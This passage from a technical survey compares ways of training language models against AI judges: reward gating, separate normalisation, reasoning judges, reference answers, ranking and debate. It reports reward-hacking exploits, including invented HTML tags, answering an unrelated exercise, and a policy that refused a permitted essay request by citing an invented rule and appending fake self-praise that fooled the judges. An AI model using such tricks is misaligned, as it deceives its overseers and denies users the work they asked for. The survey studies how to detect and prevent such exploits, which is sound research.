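| Training | 0.5-billion policy, judge | 1.5-billion policy, judge | 0.5-billion policy, exact check | 1.5-billion policy, exact check |
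|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 20.7 | 1.9 | 52.1 | 72.9 |
| KL penalty | 24.2 | 55.5 | 44.2 | 72.4 |
| Gradient penalty | 41.0 | 67.8 | 56.2 | 75.7 |

Without a penalty, the larger policy learned to exploit the judge with tricks such as extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and lost almost all its accuracy. The gradient penalty prevented this collapse and beat the KL penalty in every column. But both policies did better with an exact check and no penalty than with the judge and the gradient penalty, so stabilising the update did not make up for the weak judge.

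The size of the gradient may also give a warning without any labels. In the arithmetic runs, it rose as the policy began to exploit the judge. In a separate summarisation experiment with a gold reward model as the oracle, the size of the gradient and the trained reward model's error fell together.

The theory behind the method assumes continuous actions and a smooth true reward, and neither assumption fits language well. Changing one digit can make a correct solution wrong. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that a reward can have broad, flat regions where it is wrong. A judge that accepts almost any confident, tidy answer might have such a region. The penalty would then favour that region, and the small gradient there would give false reassurance. Ackermann and colleagues did not see this in their experiments, but detecting it would require fresh labels on the policy's current answers.

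## Gating the judge's reward with a trusted signal

The methods so far try to make the judge more accurate. A developer who also has a trusted check, such as an answer key or a set of unit tests, can use it to limit when the judge's scores count, without changing them. How the two rewards are combined matters because GRPO normalises rewards and can undo a weighting that looked safe.

### Sums, gates and separate normalisation

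Suppose a policy writes four answers to one problem. A and B match the answer key, C and D do not, and the judge gives its highest score to C. Let $c$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $j$ be the judge's score. An equally weighted sum gives a reward of $c + j$. A gate counts the judge's score only for correct answers, for instance with a reward of $c(1+j)/2$. Separate normalisation subtracts each reward's mean and divides by its standard deviation, then adds the results. The last three columns give the advantages.

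| Answer | Correct? | Judge's score | Sum | Gate | Separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.80 | +1.18 | +1.11 | +1.37 |
| B | yes | 0.60 | +0.75 | +0.88 | −0.10 |
| C | no | 0.95 | −0.64 | −1.00 | +0.46 |
| D | no | 0.65 | −1.28 | −1.00 | −1.73 |

Normalising the judge's scores separately from the answer key's stretches their narrow range until they carry as much weight as the answer key. GRPO then reinforces the incorrect response C and slightly suppresses the correct response B.

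The sum becomes a problem when all four answers are wrong. If the judge's scores stayed the same, the key would contribute nothing, and the advantages would come from the judge alone: +0.37, −1.10, +1.46 and −0.73. Cutting the judge's weight to a hundredth would not change them, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which would shrink by the same factor. The tiny prediction reward dominated in the household-task runs for the same reason. (Dr. GRPO omits this division, so a small weight would stay small.) The gate gives all four answers zero, so the policy learns nothing from the group. This is a drawback, since partial credit from a judge is most useful on problems the policy never solves.

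### Why a sum favours the easier reward

*Multi-Reward Hacking*, by Li and colleagues, analyses how adding rewards together affects training over a whole run. In its model, the policy faces one prompt and chooses among three actions, one of which earns nothing. The easy action always earns a side reward, such as a bonus for brevity, and also earns the correctness reward with probability $\eta$. The hard action earns both rewards with the same probability $\eta$. Otherwise, it earns the correctness reward alone with probability $\rho$, or nothing.

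With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the hard action is correct 91% of the time and the easy one 10%. The sum nevertheless pays 1.10 on average for the easy action and 1.01 for the hard one. In general, the easy action leads by

$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\big[f(1,0)-f(0,0)\big],$$

where $f$ is the rule that combines the two rewards. The theorem covers any rule that treats the rewards symmetrically, never pays less for an extra success, and pays more for one success than for none. If $\eta$ and $\rho$ are both below 1, GRPO ends up choosing the easy action every time, whatever the policy preferred at the start. The same holds for Dr. GRPO. In a simulation that began with 45% hard actions and 5% easy ones, the policy first moved towards the hard action and then switched, reaching 99% easy actions after about 10,000 updates.

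Much of this is what reward maximisation should do when the easy action earns a higher reward. The theorem adds that the policy still abandons the hard action even if it initially favours it. The theorem assumes yes/no rewards and replaces each noisy update with its average, without clipping or a KL penalty. It does not cover separate normalisation, under which the simulated policy could settle on either action.

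Giving the side reward a smaller weight works for Dr. GRPO, which in this model picks the hard action whenever the side reward's relative weight is below $\rho$. This isn't guaranteed with standard GRPO. At $\rho = 0.3$, even a relative weight of 0.001 was too large when the policy started out favouring the easy action. Groups without a correct answer are common at that success rate, and the weight cancels in those groups.

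### Trust-Anchored Gating

Li and colleagues' remedy, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), makes one reward the anchor and pays the others only when the anchor is satisfied. With a yes/no anchor $c$ and one side reward $s$, it pays

$$r = c\,\frac{1+\lambda s}{1+\lambda}.$$

At $\lambda = 1$, a correct answer that also earns the side reward gets 1, any other correct answer gets 0.5, and a wrong answer gets 0. When correctness is the anchor, the policy in the three-action model converges to the hard action for every positive $\lambda$, as long as the hard action sometimes succeeds on correctness alone.

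TAG chooses the anchor without being told which reward matters. It trains a separate copy of the policy on each reward for 300 steps, then picks the reward whose copy moved least from the starting policy, measured by the KL divergence per token on the copy's own answers. Measuring on the starting policy's answers can give a much lower divergence. For example, suppose training moves 5% of a policy's answers to a trick that the starting policy used once in a million answers. The divergence is about 0.49 on the new policy's answers but only 0.05 on the starting policy's answers, which almost never contain the trick. In all eight comparisons, the side reward moved the policy further than correctness did, by a factor of 2.8 to 23.

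The table gives results for Qwen3-4B on competition mathematics with two side rewards, one for answers under 200 tokens and one for a negative final answer. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer. "Solved" is pass@4, the share of test problems that the policy solved at least once in four attempts.

| Training reward | Solved, brevity reward | Average length (tokens) | Solved, negative-answer reward |
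|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 |
| Sum, equal weights | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 |
| Sum, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 |
| Smaller of the two rewards | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 |
| Separate normalisation | 0.217 | 9 | 0.021 |
| TAG | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 |

With the brevity reward, TAG kept most of the accuracy and made answers 44% shorter than correctness-only training did. The unequal weights worked for the negative-answer reward on this model, but on Qwen3-1.7B the policy collapsed to 0.040 with the same weights. Under the brevity reward, the policy trained on the equal-weight sum still collapsed with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.01$ and failed to learn with $\beta = 1$.

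Using the smaller of the two rewards is also a gate, since a short wrong answer gets zero. It failed because a correct 300-token solution also gets zero, so a nine-token guess that is right a fifth of the time has a higher expected reward. TAG avoids this by giving half the reward for correctness alone. Multiplying an answer key's result by a judge's score can cause the same problem, because a correct answer that the judge scores 0 then gets no more reward than a wrong one.

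All the side rewards in these experiments were simple rules about length, sign or running time, not judge scores. A judge's score is usually related to correctness, so adding it to the correctness reward is less dangerous than the theorem suggests. Suppose a persuasive attempt satisfies the judge 95% of the time and is correct 10% of the time, while a careful attempt satisfies the judge 70% of the time and is correct 60% of the time. The summed reward averages 1.05 for the persuasive attempt and 1.30 for the careful one. On a harder problem, where careful attempts satisfy the judge 60% of the time and are correct only 20% of the time, their average falls to 0.80, below the 1.05 for persuasive attempts. The result therefore applies best to hard problems, where Lyu and colleagues also found their exploits.

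Choosing the anchor by drift may transfer less well. It works because brevity and negative answers led to bizarre behaviour that the starting policy almost never produced. The wrong sums that the judges accepted in Zhou's and Wang's arithmetic experiments look like ordinary mistakes, and a policy might produce them without drifting far from its starting point. But a developer with an answer key already knows which reward to trust and can skip this step.

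### Judging only the correct answers

A gate restricts the judge's score to correct answers but doesn't settle how much that score should count. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *PAPO* by training Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 mathematics problems. Their judge, GPT-OSS-20B, scored the reasoning in each answer 0, 0.5 or 1, with access to a reference solution.

When the judge's score was the only reward, accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, rose to 44.0% over the first 300 steps. Accuracy then stopped improving while answers rapidly grew longer. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the training reward climbed to its maximum of 1.0.

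The collapsed policy had found a way to exploit the judge. On one number theory problem, all three of its sampled answers began sensibly, then switched to the same unrelated exercise about perpendicular vectors and solved that instead. The judge was not obviously weak, since it agreed with the majority of three human graders on 91.2% of 500 answers from the Qwen2.5-7B base model.

Multiplying the judge's score by correctness prevented the collapse, but accuracy peaked at 46.7%, hardly above the 46.3% reached with the answer key alone. Tan and colleagues attribute this to signal exhaustion, their term for the growing share of groups with identical rewards. With the answer key alone, the share of answers with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%.

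PAPO instead calculates two advantages and adds them:

$$A_i = \frac{c_i-\mu_c}{\sigma_c} + c_i\,\frac{j_i-\mu_j^{+}}{\sigma_j^{+}}.$$

The first term is the usual GRPO advantage for correctness. In the second, $\mu_j^{+}$ and $\sigma_j^{+}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the judge's scores among correct answers only. If fewer than two answers are correct, PAPO leaves this term out. The four answers in the opening example would get advantages of +2, 0, −1 and −1, so the judge's scores separate A from B but can't raise C's advantage.

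With PAPO, the policy reached 51.3% on OlympiadBench, and the share of answers with zero advantage stayed near 44%. Across five models and six benchmarks, PAPO beat the same training without the judge in 28 of 30 comparisons.

Tan and colleagues' formulas suggest that the product loses signal relative to PAPO only in mixed groups, where the gap between right and wrong answers takes up most of the product's spread and leaves little for quality. On the example group, a product would put A only 0.56 above B, while PAPO puts it 2 above. Tan and colleagues instead attribute the loss to the product's single normalisation, which they say leaves all-correct groups with similar scores almost no advantage. But when every answer is correct, the product is just the judge's score, so the product and PAPO normalise the same numbers and give identical advantages.

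Giving quality that much weight can heavily penalize correct answers. Suppose seven of eight answers are correct, and the judge gives six of them 1 and the seventh 0.5. The seventh gets +0.38 for being correct and −2.45 for its reasoning, a total of −2.07, which is not much better than the wrong answer's −2.65. A scoring mistake by the judge could therefore train the model away from good answers. This risk was probably small in PAPO's experiments, because the judge agreed with the human graders on 94.6% of correct answers. The three-level scale also helps by producing many exact ties, which GRPO ignores. A judge that reports a probability would rarely produce ties, so PAPO would magnify even trivial differences.

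Tan and colleagues tested whether the judge's scores mattered by replacing them with random numbers or with answer length. The table shows OlympiadBench accuracy in this set of runs.

| Second reward | Applied to | Best accuracy | Accuracy at step 1,090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45.0 | 43.0 |
| Judge's score | correct answers | 50.0 | 49.7 |
| Random, three levels | correct answers | 42.4 | 37.4 |
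| Length | correct answers | 47.0 | 40.5 |
| Length | all answers | 43.1 | 1.7 |

Random scores did harm, so adding variation to the reward is not enough. The two length runs show the gate's value more clearly, because rewarding long answers ruined the policy when wrong answers could earn the bonus but lowered accuracy by only a few points when only correct answers could. The judge's quality still mattered with the gate in place. A larger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, with a five-level scale raised accuracy from 51.3% to 54.7%.

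### Weighting a teacher by its reliability

*TRAC*, by Wu and colleagues, replaces the on-or-off gate with a weight between 0 and 1. Its teacher rewards each token as in on-policy distillation, which is a poor guide to correctness on its own. Even Qwen3-32B, used as the teacher, sometimes gave wrong answers higher rewards than correct ones. TRAC therefore multiplies each token's reward by

$$\lambda = \lambda_{\text{problem}}\times\lambda_{\text{answer}}\times\lambda_{\text{token}}.$$

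The problem weight falls from 1 to 0 as the teacher's average next-token entropy on the reference solution rises from 0.1 to 1.0. Computing this entropy takes one pass through the teacher, which requires much less compute than generating several attempts at the problem with it.

The answer weight is a strict gate that relies on the answer key. A correct answer keeps its teacher reward only if the teacher assigns it a higher per-token probability than the average wrong answer in the group, and a wrong answer keeps its reward only if the teacher assigns it a lower per-token probability than the average correct answer.

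The token weight falls from 1 to 0 as the teacher's entropy at that token rises from 0.2 to 1.5. Suppose the entropy is 0.37 on the reference solution, which gives a weight of 0.7, and 0.85 at the token, which gives a weight of 0.5. If the answer passes the gate, which gives a weight of 1, the combined weight is $0.7 \times 1 \times 0.5 = 0.35$. A token reward of −0.50 then becomes about −0.18.

TRAC adds the result to the advantage after GRPO has normalised the correctness reward. The order matters because a weight of zero means the teacher is unreliable, not that the answer is bad. If the teacher's reward were added before normalisation, a correct answer that didn't receive it could fall below an equally correct answer that did. The table shows how each part affected an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on the AIME competitions.

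| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with the answer key | 25.6 | 20.2 |
| Teacher reward, unweighted | 26.3 | 21.5 |
| Problem weight only | 27.9 | 23.0 |
| Answer weight only | 27.6 | 22.1 |
| Token weight only | 27.0 | 22.5 |
| All three weights | 29.5 | 24.0 |
| All three, added before normalisation | 26.8 | 22.2 |

Each AIME contest year has only 30 problems, so the 3.2-point gain from weighting on AIME 2024 is about one more problem solved. The order of the individual weights could easily be due to chance. The overall gain over GRPO is better established, since the average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 50.3 to 53.6.

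TRAC has a gap where the policy is weakest. If a group contains no correct answer, TRAC cannot compare correct and wrong answers, so the answer weight defaults to 1. The token weight may not help either, since a teacher can be confident about repetitive text like that in Cui and colleagues' collapsed run. Wu and colleagues report no such collapse, possibly because the correctness reward prevented it.

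### Gating without an answer key

The gates described so far need an answer key or tests. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a proof checker instead, and checks only one answer per group to save compute. The policy writes eight solutions, and the most common final answer becomes the candidate. Software then translates the problem and the candidate into Lean, a formal language for mathematics, and searches for a proof. If it finds one, every solution with that final answer earns 1 and the others earn 0.

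A failed search is hard to interpret. The candidate may be wrong, or the translation or proof search may have failed on a correct answer. JURY-RL then turns to a fallback called ResZero, which ignores the candidate and compares the remaining answers with one another. If the candidate's share of the group is $\alpha$, the reward is

$$r_i = \begin{cases} \alpha\,(z_i-\bar z) + \kappa\alpha^2 & \text{for the other answers,}\\ -\kappa\alpha + \kappa\alpha^2 & \text{for the candidate,}\end{cases}$$

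where $z_i$ is the share of the other minority answers that agree with answer $i$, $\bar z$ is the average of these shares, and $\kappa$ is 0.01. The rewards always add up to zero.

ResZero can leave the unproved majority answer almost unpenalised, although Chen and colleagues describe it as a penalty on that answer. Suppose four solutions end in 12, three in 10 and one in 7, and the proof search for 12 fails. After GRPO's normalisation, the advantages are about −0.02 for 12, +0.84 for 10 and −2.42 for 7. The fallback mainly promotes the runner-up and suppresses the answer that appeared only once, without evidence about either.

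The table compares fallbacks by average score on nine benchmarks in mathematics, programming, instruction following and general knowledge.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |
| Language-model judge | 34.0 | 30.9 | 41.6 |
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Proof, otherwise nothing | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Proof, otherwise majority vote | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
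| Proof, otherwise ResZero | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |

JURY-RL roughly matched training with the answer key on all three models. The comparison between fallback rewards, which apply when the proof fails, is less reliable. Rewarding the majority answer whether or not the proof succeeds is the same as majority voting, yet the two scored 7.3 points apart on Qwen2.5-7B. Chen and colleagues take the lower score as evidence that rewarding an unproved majority accelerates collapse. By their formula, though, the gap must come from variation between runs or a difference in implementation. If identical rewards can produce scores that far apart, ResZero's lead of 0.7 to 1.9 points over giving no reward after a failed proof may be chance.

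The proof checker was also an imperfect oracle. On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct, compared with 75.9% for a language-model judge. Lean checks formal statements reliably, but a faulty translation can produce a true statement that doesn't match the problem. The checker accepted 88.0% of correct answers, while the judge accepted 96.1%. Egashira and colleagues' runs suggest that accepting fewer wrong answers usually helps training more than missing some correct ones hurts it.

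### When the policy exploits the trusted check

A gate prevents only the failures that its check can detect. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) studies prompts that combine a request with constraints a program can verify, such as a word limit. The program checks the constraints exactly but doesn't check whether the response answers the request. When a constraint called for exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied with little more than "No. 0 1 2 3 4". This response passed the check but scored 2.00 out of 10 for quality, while the model's answer to the same request without the constraint scored 9.33.

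One could add a quality judge after the constraint check, but this would require running another model throughout training. Yoon and colleagues' method, CALIF, instead uses the frozen reference model that GRPO already keeps for its KL penalty. Given only the request, this model should assign a low probability to a response that ignores it.

Before training, the reference model writes one response with the constraints and one without. CALIF then calculates the average log-probability per token of each response, given the request alone. These two numbers, $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$, mark the edges of an acceptable range. If $v$ is the share of constraints that a new response satisfies and $\ell$ is its own average log-probability, the reward is

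$$r = \begin{cases} v & \ell < \ell_0,\\ v + 0.1\cdot\mathbb{1}[v>0] & \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1,\\ 0 & \ell > \ell_1.\end{cases}$$

CALIF uses the upper limit because rewarding probability without one taught the policy to write predictable, repetitive text. If $\ell_0$ exceeds $\ell_1$, CALIF drops the bonus and keeps only the upper limit.

Even this small bonus matters because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If all eight responses in a group satisfy every constraint and half of them fall in the acceptable range, those four get an advantage of +1 and the other four get −1.

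The table averages results over five model configurations with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. GPT-5.6 Sol rated quality from 1 to 10.

| Training | Constraint score (out of 100) | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Constraint check only | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

CALIF preserved quality but lost more than half of the gain in constraint satisfaction. Some of the lost gain was probably worthless, since it came from responses like the five numbers. On three other instruction-following benchmarks, CALIF beat the untrained policy on 40 of 45 measures, while training on the constraint check alone did so on 14. A judge is therefore not always necessary to guard against a narrow check. However, the method depends on the reference model answering the request well. An answer better than the reference model's usual ones might have a low probability under that model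 and miss the bonus.

### What to do with a flagged answer

Sometimes the trusted signal is a detector that flags suspicious answers rather than a check of correctness. A developer can give a flagged answer zero reward, subtract a penalty from its reward, or drop it from the group. Suppose the judge accepts four of eight answers and the detector flags one of those four as a hack. The table gives the advantages under standard GRPO.

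| Treatment | Accepted, not flagged | Rejected | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 0 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Reward of −1 | +1.13 | −0.38 | −1.89 |
| Dropped from the group | +1.15 | −0.87 | no update |

A penalty discourages the hack most strongly but also halves the pressure against ordinary wrong answers. If the other seven answers were all rejected, each would get an advantage of +0.38 because it scored higher than the penalized answer, regardless of the penalty's size.

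The detector can also flag a correct answer by mistake. That answer then gets −1.89 under the penalty, −0.77 with a reward of zero, and no update if the developer drops it. A penalty also rewards the policy for finding hacks that the detector misses. Similarly, when Lyu and colleagues blocked the dominant exploit, a new one took over.

GRAFT instead confines the update from a flagged answer to removable parameters. The policy can still learn the behaviour, which a penalty would discourage, but a developer can later delete it by removing those parameters. Because a flag no longer reduces the policy's reward, the policy has less incentive to evade the detector. An exploit that the detector misses would still train the parameters that remain.

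## Judges that reason, see references, rank or debate

A gate needs a trusted check, which many tasks lack. For those tasks, the developer can try to bring the judge closer to an oracle. The judge can reason before it scores, compare each answer with a good one, rank answers instead of scoring them, or read another model's arguments against the policy's answer. All of these methods use extra compute, and the policy can learn to exploit each in a different way.

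### Reasoning before scoring

A non-reasoning judge gives its score at once, while a reasoning judge first writes out its thinking. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) from Meta and Yale compared the two as sources of reward. (This is a different Liu from the Dr. GRPO paper.) Their oracle, gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9. They then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its scores.

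The non-reasoning judges learned only the scores. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well, a step called distillation. They then trained with GRPO on the reward

$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat s - s)^2}{81},$$

where $s$ is the oracle's score and $\hat s$ the judge's. A judge that gives 6 when the oracle gives 9 earns 0.89.

The team used these judges to train three policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, with eight answers per prompt and no KL penalty. The reward was the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each. The oracle then scored the policies' answers to 1,000 test prompts.

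With non-reasoning judges of every size, the policies hacked the reward. Most eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while the oracle's score rose and then fell. A larger judge raised the peak and delayed the fall, but a KL penalty did not prevent the fall. With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the oracle's score kept rising. The table shows how this depended on the judge's training, with agreement with the oracle scaled so that 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

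| Judge | Agreement | Oracle's view of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rise, then fall |
| 14B, no reasoning, oracle's rubrics | 89.7 | Rise, then fall |
| 4B, distilled reasoning | 85.9 | Keep rising |
| 8B, distilled reasoning | 89.3 | Keep rising |
| 4B, reasoning from GRPO alone | 85.1 | Rise, then fall |
| 8B, reasoning from GRPO alone | 86.0 | Rise, then fall |
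| 8B, distilled, medium reasoning | 86.0 | Better than with short reasoning, worse than with long |
| 8B, distilled, short reasoning | 79.9 | Severe hacking |

A judge's agreement with the oracle on a fixed set of answers poorly predicted what happened in training. The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics agreed with the oracle more than any other judge in the table, yet policies trained against it still hacked it. The smaller distilled judge agreed less, but the oracle scores of policies trained against it kept rising.

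Longer reasoning helped. The judge with the best results wrote an average of 982 tokens of reasoning per answer, compared with 200 for the judge with medium-length reasoning and 43 for the one with short reasoning. Longer reasoning takes a lot of compute because the judge has to reason about every answer the policy samples. A full run took about 120 hours on 64 A100 GPUs, half of which ran the judge.

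### How the policy impressed the oracle

Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that the high scores came from an elaborate trick. In one example, a user asked the Llama-3.1-8B policy for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success. The policy refused, citing a platform rule against writing essays. It then added a fake end-of-response marker, a note praising the refusal, and an invented rule that banned exactly what the user had asked for. gpt-oss-120b gave the refusal a 9.

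The policy used the same strategy in all of the roughly 100 outputs the team inspected. The judge's instructions already warned against such tricks. The team rewrote the instructions several times to target this one, but gpt-oss-120b still missed it.

The trick also worked on another judge, GPT-4.1, which compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model on the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. The Llama policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. It invented user requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as real.

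So "keep rising" in the table means that the policies learned to fool the oracle too. Another possible explanation for why distillation mattered, then, is that a small judge that imitates the oracle's reasoning also acquires its blind spots, so an exploit that works on the small judge works on the oracle. When an exploit works only on a non-reasoning judge, the oracle's score falls. The experiment cannot confirm this explanation, but it fits both the distilled judges' success and the failure of the judges trained with GRPO alone.

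A stronger model can therefore serve as an oracle only for the kinds of answer on which someone has checked it, and training can move the policy toward other kinds. Recalibrating on fresh labels from gpt-oss-120b would not have helped here, because it would have labelled the refusals excellent. Having a person read a sample of high-scoring outputs, as the researchers did, is an easy precaution.

### Judges with a reference answer

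Zhou's de-anchored judge solved each arithmetic problem itself before looking at the policy's answer. For an open-ended request, a developer can instead show the judge a good answer from a stronger model or a person. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026; not the Shi of *Oracle-RLAIF*) tested this with 11 open models as judges. The judges had to choose the better of two answers in five datasets with human verdicts, and GPT-4o wrote the references for most of the datasets.

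The team's prompt, RefEval, tells the judge to check facts against the reference and to mark down material that goes beyond it. Judges averaged 79.1% accuracy with RefEval, compared with 73.7% with a similar prompt that had no reference. Two older prompts that included a reference but gave little guidance on using it averaged 74.0% and 74.8%. Weak judges gained the most. The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model rose from 61.2% to 69.6%, while that of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 85.6% to 85.9%.

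Shi and colleagues trained with DPO rather than GRPO. They first had DeepSeek-V3 answer 60,000 prompts, at a cost of about $40, and trained each policy to imitate those answers. The policy then wrote five new answers per prompt and judged all ten pairs of them itself, with DeepSeek-V3's answer as the reference. DPO trained it to prefer its best answer to its worst. The table gives scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where a language model compares each answer with one from GPT-4.

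| Training | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then DPO, word overlap with reference | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| Then DPO, self-judging without reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Then DPO, self-judging with reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Then DPO, separate reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

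Adding a reference to self-judging raised scores by 2 to 6 points, which brought it level with ArmoRM, a reward model trained on preference labels. References also helped when they came from GPT-4o-mini rather than a top model, adding 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard for the Llama policy.

These runs put little pressure on the judge. The policy wrote all its answers before DPO began and trained on them only once, so it could not try an exploit, earn a reward and try again, as a policy does over hundreds of GRPO steps. Language models also scored both tests, and the refusing Llama policy had fooled an earlier version of one of them, Arena-Hard-V2. Giving the judge a reference does not guarantee reliable grading under GRPO either, since several of Lyu and colleagues' judges had one and still accepted answers with no mathematics in them.

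A judge that sees a reference can also penalise a good answer for differing from it. RefEval's rule against extra material suits factual questions better than stories. With Qwen, the reference helped substantially on coding and mathematics but less on creative tasks.

### Ranking instead of scoring

A judge that only ranks answers gives no scores to match to probabilities, so calibration in the narrow sense doesn't apply. The simplest way to use a ranking in GRPO is to assign scores by rank, such as 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four answers. The usual formula then gives advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. To avoid relying on calibrated scores, *GOPO* (2026) replaces GRPO's advantage with a rank-based one. It reports better policies than GRPO on tasks without exact checks, where reward models' scores are noisy and poorly calibrated.

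*Oracle-RLAIF*, by Shi and colleagues, uses a more complicated rule called GRPOrank. It compares the oracle's ranking with the policy's own, which comes from sorting the answers by the total log-probability the policy assigns them. (Total log-probability tends to favour short answers.) Ranks start at 0 for the best. If the oracle ranks an answer $k$ and the policy ranks it $\hat k$, the penalty and advantage are

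$$\delta_i = 1 - \frac{D(\hat k_i)}{D(k_i)}, \qquad \hat A_i = \bar\delta - \delta_i,$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the group's average penalty. The discount $D$ makes mistakes near the top count for more. The worked values in the paper fit $D(k) = \log_2(2+k)/(1+k)$, although the printed formula divides by the logarithm instead. For ranks 0 to 3, the worked version gives 1, 0.79, 0.67 and 0.58.

Suppose the oracle ranks four answers A, B, C, D, and the policy agrees except that it finds B more probable than A.

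| Answer | Oracle's rank | Policy's rank | Penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.21 | −0.22 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −0.26 | +0.25 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 | −0.01 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 0 | −0.01 |

The best answer gets a negative advantage, and the answer that the policy already overrates gets a positive one. Maximising the GRPO objective with these advantages would make the policy's mistake worse. The paper describes penalties as lying between 0 and 1, but raising B's penalty to zero would still leave A at −0.16. Minimising the objective would push A and B in the right direction, and the paper's pseudocode calls for gradient descent, although its text says the method maximises the objective. The code behind the results may therefore differ from the formulas. When the two rankings agree completely, every advantage is zero, so the policy gets no push towards A even if it gives all four answers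 almost equal probability.

Shi and colleagues report good results. They started from a 7-billion-parameter video model and compared their method with VLM-RLAIF, which uses PPO and a reward model's scores. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Video benchmark | VLM-RLAIF | Oracle-RLAIF |
|---|---|---|
| MSVD | 68.5 | 72.9 |
| MSRVTT | 54.2 | 59.2 |
| ActivityNet | 46.1 | 48.1 |
| Video-MME, overall | 36.2 | 42.4 |
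| Video-MME, temporal perception | 49.8 | 71.0 |
| Video-MME, action recognition | 27.3 | 39.0 |
| Video-MME, spatial perception | 35.1 | 32.5 |
| Video-MME, spatial reasoning | 55.0 | 51.2 |

Video-MME is the most reliable of the four tests because it uses multiple-choice questions, while GPT-3.5 marked the answers on the other three. The two methods differ in both optimiser and feedback, and no run used ordinary GRPO with scores, so the gains can't be attributed to ranking. The ranker was also a modest oracle. To keep the comparison fair, the team trained it the same way as VLM-RLAIF's reward model, but without the video captions that model had used.

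Ranking discards the size of the differences between answers. The table shows two hypothetical groups with the same order but very different scores.

| Answer | Close group, score | GRPO | Spread group, score | GRPO | Ranks alone, either group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | +0.60 | 0.95 | +1.72 | +1.34 |
| B | 0.94 | +0.58 | 0.40 | −0.38 | +0.45 |
| C | 0.93 | +0.55 | 0.35 | −0.57 | −0.45 |
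| D | 0.10 | −1.73 | 0.30 | −0.76 | −1.34 |

In the close group, ranking suppresses C, which is almost as good as A. In the spread group, it reinforces B, a poor answer. Even if all four answers are equally good, a forced ranking produces full-size advantages.

Judges are also least reliable when the differences are small. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tested language models as judges of simulated spacecraft landing attempts, using scores, rankings and pairwise comparisons. The judges almost always ranked two attempts correctly when exactly one ended in a crash, but on near ties their accuracy was close to chance in every format. Rank-based training gives these near-random orderings the same weight as clear ones, unless the judge can declare a tie.

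A judge that gives only yes/no verdicts produces too many ties. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* compared such verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 in GRPO training. Ratings produced fewer ties in every setting and the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons. They won seven of eight comparisons with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, but only three of eight with the other judge, which suggests that a finer scale helps only if the judge can distinguish responses of similar quality.

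### Debate

A judge may miss an error that it would recognise if someone pointed it out, so debate training adds a critic to point out errors. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that training the debaters with DPO raised a judge's accuracy by four percentage points. It did not test whether debate stops a policy from learning to fool its judge.

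Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class against a fixed, weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The policy worked on competition mathematics problems whose answers the researchers knew but hid from the judge. The judge could solve 67% of the test problems itself. The policy started slightly below that and soon overtook it.

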